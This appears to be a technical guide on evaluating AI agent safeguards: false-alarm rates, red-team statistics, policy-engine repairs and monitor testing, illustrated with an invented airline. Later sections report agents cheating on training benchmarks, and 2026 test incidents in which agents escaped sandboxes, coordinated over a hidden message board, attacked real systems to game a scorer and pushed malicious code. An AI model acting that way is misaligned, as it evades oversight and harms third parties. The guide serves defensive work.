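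The judge with the 0.4% rate per call would interrupt about twice as many 25-call trajectories as a check with a rate of 4.7% per trajectory. Because the chance of an interruption grows with length, the same judge would interrupt 2% of five-call refunds and 33% of hundred-call investigations. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, which found that 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The judge would interrupt 3.9% of ten-call trajectories.

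The formula assumes that false alarms are independent, but they tend to cluster, because whatever triggers one in a task often triggers another. Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured this with a detector that reads a model's internal activity to predict whether it is about to leak a secret. Raghav set the detector to flag 5% of harmless calls. The agent made a median of 23 calls in episodes without a leak, so independent false alarms would have affected about 69% of those episodes. The detector flagged 59% of them.

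If each trajectory had 25 calls, the airline would run 40,000 trajectories a day. Its 4,000 daily false alarms could fall on as many as 4,000 trajectories or on as few as 160, if every call in them were flagged. The per-call false-alarm rate is 0.4% in both cases.

Counting by trajectory can also overstate a check's recall. *DreamGuard* (2026) follows a common convention of counting a whole trajectory as flagged if it contains a single flag. Under this convention, a check that flagged 0.4% of calls at random would count as catching 9.5% of harmful 25-call trajectories. To avoid this, the airline could count a harmful trajectory as caught only if the check stopped the harmful call or an earlier step that the harm depended on.

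A system can also check each call separately but decide whether to pause the agent based on the whole trajectory. The airline could deny every flagged call but pause the agent only after a second flag in the same trajectory. If false alarms were independent, this would pause about 0.45% of harmless trajectories instead of 9.5%. The true figure would be higher, since an agent often reacts to a denial by trying something similar.

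### When an attacker can try again

The same formula applies to attacks. If each fraudulent email has a 1% chance of getting a refund, and the attempts are independent, a fraudster who sends 100 has a good chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Several published tests give success rates for both one attempt and many, so they offer a check on the formula. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* has figures for an older Claude model, and VentureBeat has them for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operates a computer through its screen, without added safeguards:

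| Model | Success with one attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula's estimate is too high every time, probably because a single-attempt rate averages over easy and hard targets. Suppose an attack always succeeds on one task in a hundred and never on the other ninety-nine. Its average success rate is 1% whether the attacker makes one attempt or a hundred. Real tests fall somewhere between this extreme and fully independent attempts.

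An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts, so the airline can't calculate its risk over many attempts from the rate for one. It has to measure that risk by running repeated attempts, which the US standards agency NIST also suggests may give more realistic results.

The airline can partly control the number of attempts. If it stopped a sender after five suspicious emails, the 63% in the first example would fall to 4.9%. A determined fraudster would open more accounts, so the limit should also cover attempts that share a payment card or target the same booking.

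### What a clean red-team run rules out

Suppose the airline's red team makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, a run of 300 failures would occur about 5% of the time:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

Any higher rate would make such a run even less likely, so 1% is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. A shortcut for finding this limit is to divide three by the number of attempts. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the shortcut for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

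300 clean attempts do not rule out the 1% success rate that gave the fraudster a 63% chance over 100 independent emails. To get that chance below 5%, the airline would need to cut the success rate to about 0.05% per email, and showing that it had done so would take nearly 6,000 clean attempts.

The attempts also have to be independent, which they often aren't. In the outside test of auto mode described earlier, all 720 attempts failed against each Claude model. Dividing three by 720 gives a bound of 0.4%. But the testers tried each of 72 injections ten times, and if an injection that fails once nearly always fails again, the evidence is closer to 72 independent attempts, which would put the bound closer to 4%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes across 129 browser scenarios. If each counts as one independent attempt, the success rate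 on similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%.

In an adaptive search, an attacker model reads each result before writing its next email, so the attempts have no single success rate to estimate. A search that failed after 300 attempts may have spent them all refining one bad idea, or it may have been one attempt away from success when the budget ran out. The airline can get a valid bound by treating each whole search as one attempt. If it ran 60 searches from scratch, each with 100 emails, and all failed, it could conclude that such a search succeeds at most about 5% of the time. This takes 6,000 emails, but the result is much closer to what the airline wants to know.

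Even that bound applies only to attackers who search in the same way against the same kind of agent. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, which would put the upper bound at 1.5%. When the model operated a graphical interface instead, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Willison (2026) wrote that 6,000 failed attempts in one test gave no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. He still advised against deploying an agent where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

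The airline might also test ten kinds of attack, with 300 clean attempts each, and add the ten bounds to get 10%. That would be too pessimistic, because the ten true rates are unlikely to all be at their upper limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes how this pessimism compounds when people combine such bounds.

### How much a second check adds

Suppose the airline adds a second check that misses 20% of harmful calls, and blocks a call if either check flags it. A harmful call now gets through only if both miss it:

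Missed by both = missed by the first × share of those that the second also misses

If the second check does as well on the first check's misses as on everything else, the result is 0.17 × 0.20 = 3.4%. But if the second check also misses every call that the first one missed, the result is still 17%. So out of 100 harmful calls a day, anywhere from 3 to 17 might get through, and knowing each check's error rate does not narrow the range. (In principle the result could even be zero, if the checks never missed the same call.)

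Auto mode has two layers, a detector for hostile text and a judge. Anthropic says their protection compounds, but its article does not report how often both fail on the same attack.

Anthropic's later study of 1,053 dangerous commands does allow such a calculation. People blocked 13.6% of the commands overall, but only about 5% of those the classifier had missed, so those commands were apparently harder for people too. If their errors had been independent, about 100 commands would have gotten past both the classifier and the people, but 110 did. The difference is small only because people missed most of the commands anyway.

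The airline can measure overlap the same way. It would collect harmful calls from its red team and its incident records, run each one through both checks without letting either verdict affect the other, and calculate what share of the first check's misses the second check also misses. To estimate that share to within about ten percentage points, the airline would need around 60 calls that the first check missed, which means testing about 350 harmful calls. It should then let the red team attack both checks together, since an attacker who has to get past both will look for weaknesses they share.

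Checks that use different information probably overlap less. Tether, which traces a command's effects, and auto mode, which reads its text, are a likely example. However, Sistla and colleagues did not report how the two perform together on the same attacks.

A second check also adds its own false alarms. If it also wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless calls, the airline could have nearly 8,000 false stops a day instead of 4,000. The airline could avoid this by blocking only the calls that both checks flag, as auto mode's two stages do, but it would then miss more harmful calls. Raghav tried this with his detector and a second check on the same input. At a strict threshold, the detector alone caught 10 of 38 leaking episodes, while the best pair caught 9.

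### Choosing a threshold

Many checks produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold score at which to stop a call. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes two ways to choose it. The operator can assign a weight to each kind of error and pick the threshold with the lowest weighted total, or set a limit on false alarms and pick the threshold with the highest recall within that limit.

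Suppose the airline estimates that a missed harmful call costs $2,000 on average and a false stop costs $3, which covers the passenger's wait and two minutes of a reviewer's time. It tests four thresholds on labelled calls. Apart from the 0.4% and 83%, all these figures are invented:

| False-positive rate | Recall | Harmful calls missed | False stops | Daily cost | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
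| 2% | 95% | 5 | 20,000 | $70,000 | 670 hours |
| 0.4% | 83% | 17 | 4,000 | $46,000 | 136 hours |
| 0.1% | 70% | 30 | 1,000 | $63,000 | 36 hours |
| 0.05% | 60% | 40 | 500 | $81,500 | 19 hours |

The setting in the second row costs the least. Raising the false-stop rate from 0.4% to 2% would prevent 12 more harmful calls, saving $24,000, but the extra 16,000 false stops would cost $48,000. The change would be worthwhile only if each missed harmful call cost more than $4,000. The airline should use different thresholds for different tools, since a wrongly sent medical document may cost far more than a wrongly issued voucher.

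These trade-offs depend on how common harm is, so the airline can't copy them from a test with equal numbers of flawed and correct items. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a model that checked other models' work missed 1.4% of flawed items and rejected 39% of correct ones. When it also received a detailed record of how the work had been done, it missed none but rejected 60% of the correct ones. If flawed and correct items are equally common, adding the record is worthwhile only when a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If 100 items in a million are flawed, a miss would have to be about 150,000 times as bad.

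The cheapest threshold also needs 136 hours of review a day. Five reviewers working eight hours each can handle 1,200 alarms, so only the last two rows fit. Settling for 0.1% would cost $17,000 a day more than the cheapest threshold, even counting the extra review that the cheapest threshold needs. The airline could hire twelve more reviewers, but it should first try to shorten the queue. If 800,000 of the daily calls are harmless look-ups that fixed rules can allow, the judge assesses only the other 200,000. At the same error rates, that leaves about 880 alarms, which take 29 hours to review, and the airline still catches 83 harmful calls. The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because look-ups are easy to judge and the false-positive rate on the remaining calls may be higher.

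At the rates in OpenAI's internal figures from real use, the airline's judge would make 72,000 reviews and 700 denials a day. Those figures came from coding agents in a sandbox, so the airline's own numbers could be very different. Judges with similar accuracy can also create different workloads. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

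The table assumes that reviewers never release a harmful call. In Yan's study, a model referred doubtful actions to people, who approved 46% of the overreach. If the airline's reviewers did the same at the 0.4% threshold, they would release 38 of the 83 harmful calls the judge had caught, and 55 would get through instead of 17. Automatic denial would be safer for refunds, with people handling only the cases that a passenger or an agent appeals.

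More alarms could make reviewers worse still. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a check that sends a person 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because the reviewer tires. The reviewers in its study also agreed only moderately when they labelled 125 agent actions by risk, so some "false" alarms are disagreements about what counts as harmful.

The airline should test the threshold on calls that weren't used to set it. When Raghav set a threshold to flag about 5% of the harmless episodes in his detector's training data, it flagged 29% of new harmless episodes. Reviewers need testing as well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, planting known errors in the queue and tracking how many the reviewers catch. If the workload exceeds the limit, the airline would have to slow its agents, pause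 the less important ones or add reviewers.

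## Turning red-team findings into tested rules

Suppose the invented airline's red team reports that a stranger's email led an agent to pay $400 to a card that wasn't used to buy the ticket. Nobody expected this, because the policy engine already denies refunds to other cards. Blocking the sender would be the quickest response, but it would stop only one fraudster's address. The airline needs a fix that stops every payment of this kind, still lets honest passengers get their money, and is easy to withdraw if it proves wrong.

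### Reproducing the failure and finding its cause

The engineers first repeat the attack in the test copy of the service, with the same bookings, inbox, model version and rules that the red team used. Agents behave differently from run to run, so the engineers run the attack twenty times, and the payment goes through in six. They will use this success rate to decide how many runs they need to test a change. If they ran the attack only five times after a change that did nothing, they would still have a 17% chance of seeing no success (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17). With twenty runs, that chance falls below 0.1%.

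They also save the harmful tool call so they can send it straight to the policy engine without running the agent. Because the rules are deterministic, one try is enough to show whether the engine stops that call. They still need the full runs to find out whether the agent then reaches the same outcome some other way.

To find the cause, the engineers compare the payment system's records with the engine's log. The $400 payment is in the records, but the log has no decision about it. The agent had not used the refund tool at all. It had used a tool for paying luggage compensation, which the airline introduced after taking its inventory and never connected to the engine. Other causes would have left different traces:

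| Cause | What the records would contain | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked route | A payment without a decision | Put the route behind the engine or remove it |
| Too broad a permission | An allowed call, using access that none of the agent's tasks need | Withdraw the access |
| Faulty rule | An allowed call that a rule should have denied | Correct the rule or the source of its facts |
| Judge's error | An approval by the model judge in a case no rule settled | Write a rule if code can decide, or give the judge the missing facts |
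| Model's own behavior | A harmful call that nothing in the agent's input prompted | Limit what the agent can do and tell the model's developer |

The agent also contributed to the failure by following a stranger's instructions, which a better model might have ignored. The engineers should still start with the unchecked route, because it would stay open even if the airline changed models.

### Choosing a repair that covers the whole class

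A rule against paying that particular card would fail as soon as the fraudster used another. A rule for the compensation tool would work better, but the next tool that pays out money could have the same gap. The airline therefore moves the payment key to the gateway, so that no tool can pay anyone without a decision from the engine. A tool that someone forgets to register then cannot pay at all. One rule covers the rest:

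```
when the agent calls any tool that gives a customer money or credit:

    if it goes to the card or account that paid for the booking
                    -> apply the usual limits
    otherwise       -> ask a supervisor
```

The words "or credit" bring in travel vouchers.

Testing this rule will take weeks. The gap stays open in the meantime, so the airline has staff approve every compensation payment that an agent proposes. If there are 600 a day and each takes two minutes, the reviews add up to 20 hours of work a day, which the airline can keep up for a few weeks but not forever.

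### Replaying old attacks and ordinary traffic

The engineers next run the new rule against every attack that has succeeded before, since a repair can reopen an old gap. Microsoft offers two open-source tools for this kind of cycle, the Agent Control Specification (the policy layer described earlier) and ASSERT, which it describes as a framework for testing an agent against a company's own policy. Microsoft (2026) recommends running ASSERT to find where the agent breaks the policy, placing controls at the checkpoints where they would prevent those failures, and then running ASSERT again.

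Testing the rule on ordinary traffic matters just as much. Suppose the airline replays last month's 18,000 compensation payments and finds that the rule would have sent 1,100 of them to a supervisor. Most of these went to passengers whose employers had bought the tickets, and they were correct because the money for a lost suitcase belongs to the passenger. The airline adds a condition that also accepts a card the passenger had verified before the luggage went missing. A fraudster who adds a card afterwards does not meet this condition. The rule now refers 150 payments a month, or about five a day.

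The engineers need to run this replay on the facts as they stood when each payment was made. With current records, a card that a passenger verified yesterday would make last month's payment look acceptable, even though the card was unverified at the time.

### Keeping some attacks back

Adjusting a rule until it stops fifty known attacks gives only weak evidence that it will stop a new one. The airline should therefore hold out some attacks that the people or models writing the rule never see. It should split the attacks by cause rather than at random, because if two emails exploit the same gap and one goes in each group, the rule is effectively tested on an attack its writers already knew.

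Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) faced the same problem in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, where they used AI agents to find ways of training misbehavior out of models. For each kind of misbehavior, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks, while the researchers kept another hidden. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

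The researchers scored each benchmark by how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

Share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

They then combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. The airline could score its repairs this way across families of attack, so that good results against emails don't hide a complete failure against chat messages.

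A held-out set also loses its value with use. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, so they treated it as part of the selection and relied on separate audits with Petri for the further tests. If the airline tries ten versions of its rule and keeps the one that does best on the held-out attacks, that version's score is probably too high. The airline then needs attacks from someone who has not seen the rule, like those Anthropic got from Apollo Research for its classifier.

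### Observing, enforcing and rolling back

The rule then goes live in observe-only mode, where the engine records each verdict but blocks nothing. AgentCore has a log-only mode that does this. Akamai's *Agent Security*, a product brief, describes a monitoring service that starts read-only and lets the customer turn on blocking for chosen agents. Live traffic may include cases that were missing from the replayed month, such as school groups flying in June whose teacher paid for thirty tickets. If the engineers change the rule to handle such cases, they have to repeat the replays.

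Observing does not show how agents react to a denial, so the airline enforces the rule in stages, first in 5% of conversations, then in 25%, then in all of them. It applies the rule to either all of a conversation or none of it, because an agent subject to the rule on one call but not the next would behave unpredictably. Staff continue to approve compensation payments in conversations without the rule, because otherwise a fraudster could keep starting new conversations until he reached one of these.

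The 5% stage covers about 30 compensation payments a day. A fault that affects one payment in 50 would appear roughly every other day, but one that affects one in 1,000 would take about a month to appear. Rare faults will therefore remain when the system goes into full use, so passengers need a way to appeal.

If the rule goes badly wrong, the airline should return to having staff approve every payment rather than restore the previous version, which let the fraudster take $400. It should practice this switch before the first stage and let a single engineer make it at any hour. Any change that lets more payments through should need a second person's agreement.

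### How attackers helped to repair Tether

Sistla and colleagues went through a similar cycle with Tether, the engine that tries out each command in a disposable sandbox. They built a small mock environment with a few secret and protected files. An attacking agent received an ordinary task and a harmful one, which was either to send a secret file to an outside address or to tamper with a protected file. There were ten tasks, five for each goal. They told the agent to get past the monitor and gave it up to 15 rounds per task, each lasting at most 30 executed turns or 20 denials.

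The attack success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the researchers closed gaps that the attacks had exposed in how it traced the effects of commands. They argue that every bypass of a rule-based monitor has a definite cause that a programmer can fix, whereas a model judge with reworded instructions may still fail on similar inputs. Anthropic tried rewording its judge's instructions without success, which supports the claim about model judges.

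The researchers also looked for gaps the attacker might miss. They generated random sequences of file operations for which they knew the correct verdict, carried out each operation using a randomly chosen method, and compared Tether's verdict with the correct one. This kind of test suits repairs meant to close a whole class of gaps, because it covers many variants that no attacker has tried yet.

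The 0% needs several qualifications. If the 40% means four tasks out of ten, then zero out of ten is still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 26%. The researchers also seem to have used the same tasks to find the gaps and to check the repairs, with no attacks held out. Before each command ran, a model decided whether it was of a kind Tether can analyze, and if not, the attacker had to try something else, a restriction real attackers don't face. Gemini 3.8 Flash was both the attacker and the model that made this decision, and any command it wrongly excluded was never tested against Tether.

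### When AI drafts the rules

Writing the rules themselves can take far longer than repairing one. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took security specialists about five years. For Tether, they had a language model do much of the drafting:

1. The model receives a description of the environment and the safety goals, and proposes a policy.
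2. The researchers run the policy on recorded trajectories to find rules that need improvement.
3. They check whether the policy still has the safety properties they want, such as never letting an agent gain administrator rights after it has read untrusted data.

The model then revises the policy, and the cycle repeats until the properties hold and the policy no longer blocks too much ordinary work. In the third step, a model tries to prove the property or to find a sequence of permitted actions that violates it. The proof checker Lean rejects any faulty proof, so the researchers don't have to trust the model's reasoning. If the model finds neither, it remains unknown whether the property holds.

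The second and third steps find different mistakes. Recorded trajectories can show that a rule stops people from installing software, which a proof about secrecy would never reveal. A proof attempt can expose a dangerous sequence that is not in any recording.

AgentCore also drafts Cedar rules from English sentences and checks them, but a rule can pass every check and still differ from what its author meant. Suppose a manager at the invented airline writes: "Agents may pay luggage compensation only for a claim that we have approved." The drafted rule allows a payment if the booking has an approved claim. For a passenger with an approved claim of $200, it would decide as follows:

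| Proposed payment | Drafted rule | What the manager meant |
|---|---|---|
| $200 to the passenger | Allow | Allow |
| $200 to a stranger, citing her claim | Allow | Deny |
| Another $200 to the passenger for the same claim | Allow | Deny |
| $200 to a passenger whose claim is still under review | Deny | Deny |

A solver could correctly prove that the rule never allows a payment without an approved claim, but the rule could still allow a payment to the wrong person or a second payment on the same claim. The manager took it for granted that the money would go to the person who made the claim, and only once, and so left both conditions out of the original sentence. Translating the rule back into English would not help much, because the translation would closely resemble that sentence. It would be better for the manager to decide a dozen concrete cases before seeing the draft rule, including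 some that the red team suggests, and then compare those decisions with the rule's results.

The safety properties can have the same flaw. The airline's proof that no *refund* goes to a stranger's card would still hold if the compensation tool paid strangers.

### Repairing the model by training

A policy engine's rules can't prevent every failure. If an agent wrongly tells a passenger that her claim is hopeless, there is no payment or cancellation for the engine to deny. The remaining option is to train the model to behave differently, and Chen and colleagues tested how much of that work AI can do.

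The researchers studied ten kinds of misbehavior, including deception, obeying prompt injections and agreeing with users who are wrong. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and used the score to plan its next attempt. An evaluator disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

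In all ten cases, the best-scoring method also improved results on the hidden benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, though the researchers could not revise theirs after seeing results. In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the fully trained version that Anthropic released.

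The agents sometimes cheated. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance. An engineer who reruns a failing test until it passes makes the same mistake, perhaps without noticing, so the airline should set the number of runs in advance.

This approach needs a benchmark for the failure, and the airline had none for strangers' compensation claims until its red team found the problem. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn more broadly that automated research of this kind may contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, and leave a developer wrongly confident that a model is safe. Chen and colleagues reduce this danger by using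 fixed tests rather than opinion to judge what works, but the tests can still measure the wrong thing.

For the $400 payment, a rule is a better fix than retraining the model. It applies to every model the airline might use, staff can read it, and they can withdraw it without affecting anything else. Training makes misbehavior less likely in many situations that nobody has written a rule for, but some risk remains, and the next version of the model may behave differently. Most companies also can't retrain a commercial model, but the airline can send the fraudster's email to the model's developer, who can include similar attacks in future training.

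### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor who samples the engine's log would never have found the $400 payment, because the log had no entry for it. She should start from the payment system's records and look for the engine's decision on each one. Software can make this comparison for every payment, cancellation and email. A payment with no matching decision means the agents have a route around the engine.

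Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI Agent* recommends recording each decision's verdict, the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval that the policy required. The auditor can then run the same version on the same inputs and check that the verdict is the same. The record should come from the engine and the payment system, not from the agent's account of what it did. When Microsoft announced an AI transparency initiative in November 2026, it said that organizations often cannot reconstruct what happened between a request and its outcome, and that existing controls cannot independently verify models' reports of their own behavior.

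The auditor should read a sample of denials together with what the agent did next. A rule that has denied nothing for six months may be unnecessary or may have become disconnected, and replaying an old attack will show which. The auditor should also review overrides. If supervisors approve 98% of the payments a rule sends them, the rule may be referring too many harmless payments, or the supervisors may have stopped reading the requests.

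She also needs a list of every person and program that can change the rules. An AI system that drafts rules should not be able to put them into force. The list should also include those that can change the facts the rules depend on, because an employee who can mark a card as verified can redirect a payment without editing any rule.

Companies with hundreds of agents first have to know whether each agent has the controls it should. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026) presents Foundry Safety, which combines a policy engine, tests, red-teaming and a compliance dashboard. An administrator can look up which agents violate a given policy, or which policies a given agent violates. The policies cover approved models, tools and network destinations, and required safety controls.

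Microsoft says the dashboard confirms that controls are "assigned, in place, and holding", three claims that need separate evidence. The airline's payment rule is assigned once company policy requires it for every agent that can pay customers. It is in place once every gateway runs the current version. To show that it is holding, the airline needs test results in which attacks fail through every payment tool and honest payments go through. Checking each agent's settings can establish the first two claims but not the third.

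### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Some of this evidence will also help companies comply with Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The safeguards must be proportionate to the risk and to the system's autonomy. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action, though certain uses of biometric identification need confirmation by two people.

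Article 14 also says that overseers should remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. An approval button would be weak evidence of that awareness, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. Records showing that reviewers had a manageable workload and caught planted errors would be stronger evidence. A policy engine can support human overseers, but it can't replace them under Article 14.

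The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it. According to the National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, including Article 14 in section 2. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

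The invented airline's refund agents probably don't count as high-risk, because customer refunds are not among the uses the Act lists. An agent that ranked applicants for cabin-crew jobs would normally count. If the airline built that agent itself, Article 14 would apply directly to the airline as the provider.

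## What the incidents of 2026 showed

In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents they were testing had attacked other people's live systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Claude models in tests for Anthropic breached three organizations, and agents at AISI tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. All the agents were being tested on hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack these targets. The testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers get, to measure what the models could do without them. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a deployed policy engine or model judge fails, but better evidence about containment, monitoring and how people respond to alarms.

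### A route that no check covered

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent receives software with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but some agents got onto the internet through a shared internal service that supplied software packages.

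In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says that between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 production workers at Hugging Face, which are programs that process datasets. The agents also obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Since 9 July, agents had also been using other third parties' systems, including an account whose credentials had leaked and a customer's container on the cloud platform Modal.

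The network boundary should have stopped the agents from reaching the internet. On 9 July it blocked one agent's direct attempt, but the agent then got out through the package service. An inventory of what the agents could reach should have included that service and everything it could reach.

OpenAI had already tried to close this gap. On 5 July it took the service offline because agents had gained administrator access to it, and the next day it launched a rebuilt version with tighter restrictions. Within two days, agents had reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. After the breach, OpenAI removed the service from this environment. It also put high-risk work behind two independent layers of network isolation, so that a single flaw should no longer be enough to give agents internet access. Unlike the earlier repair, this one covers the whole class of failure,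 but the report includes no test of it against the models that got past the old design.

A planned red team could probably have found at least some of these flaws first, since the agents found them without anyone asking. OpenAI says it is developing automated tests that use its own models to check its research environments, and describes continuous red-teaming by agents as work in progress.

### What 1,200 agents did together

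OpenAI let three researchers investigate how the agents behaved. Two were from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and one was from the research group Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

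The agents were supposed to be isolated. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the package service to leave a message asking for help. Within hours, more than 50 others had found it and joined in. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check. The agents spent days looking for ways to defeat it anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

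About 700 agents took part in the attack, including the vast majority of those using the board on the afternoon of 11 July. The other 500 were not necessarily showing restraint, since many of them may not have been using the board at the time.

Communication made the attack possible in several ways. An agent that found working credentials could post them for hundreds of others to use. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the rest. One agent became a coordinator and issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

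FORGE, which applies rules to how agents influence each other, would probably not have helped. It covers only messages that pass through software it monitors, and nobody had planned this channel. A simpler defense is to give each agent separate credentials and storage. OpenAI did part of this on 5 and 6 July by withdrawing a credential that many agents shared, but the agents had built a new board by 8 July. Complete separation has not been tested.

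Checking each agent individually might have been enough in this case. OpenAI ran its auto-review judge on some of the recorded trajectories and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI calls this result preliminary and doesn't say how many trajectories it tested or how many harmless actions the judge would also have flagged. A replay also can't show what the agents would have tried after a denial, and these agents were unusually persistent.

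Future groups may be harder to catch this way. In a LessWrong forum discussion of the investigation, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter worried that harmful coordination might not be obvious from any single transcript. The person handling alerts could be responsible for hundreds of agents and would rely on summaries written by other models, which might describe the agents' behavior too favorably.

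The investigators had a similar problem. They spent six days on site and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded the first appearance of a message board in May, and could redact non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

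### Environments set up wrongly

Anthropic's models were solving capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent attacks a fictional company's network to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models' instructions stated that they had no internet access. They did have access, and didn't need to break out of the test environment to get it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment.

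In the most serious case, the fictional company shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and then compromised a company's application.

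Trying to contact an outside address before the first run, as suggested earlier for the airline, would have revealed the open connection immediately. This measure has the strongest support of any in this section because its success doesn't depend on how a model would have reacted. Anthropic says that either validating the internet routes or monitoring in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It also says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behavior, but it describes no test of this.

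The models' own judgment was an unreliable safeguard. Opus 4.7 recognized in all four runs that the system was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it realized its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic cautions against reading much into three uncontrolled cases.

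AISI, by contrast, gave its agents internet access on purpose so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous hacking requests, so its results do not measure deployed safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models on a hacking exercise. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, all between 25 and 28 July. Two of the actions came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 from Mythos 5.

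If each run used a single model, Mythos 5 acted outside its task in 9 of its 43 runs. That rate is high, but it comes from one difficult exercise. Most of the 19 actions were also part of a sustained effort by one agent, so they were not independent. That agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. It also sent harmful files to real people and left instructions for other AI systems to find. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

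A boundary rule that let agents read from a website but not write to it would have allowed most downloads and blocked the malicious submission, provided the agents had no other way out. AISI is now adding finer network controls, requiring a justification for any internet access, and introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organization disclosed similar cases on the same day as AISI.

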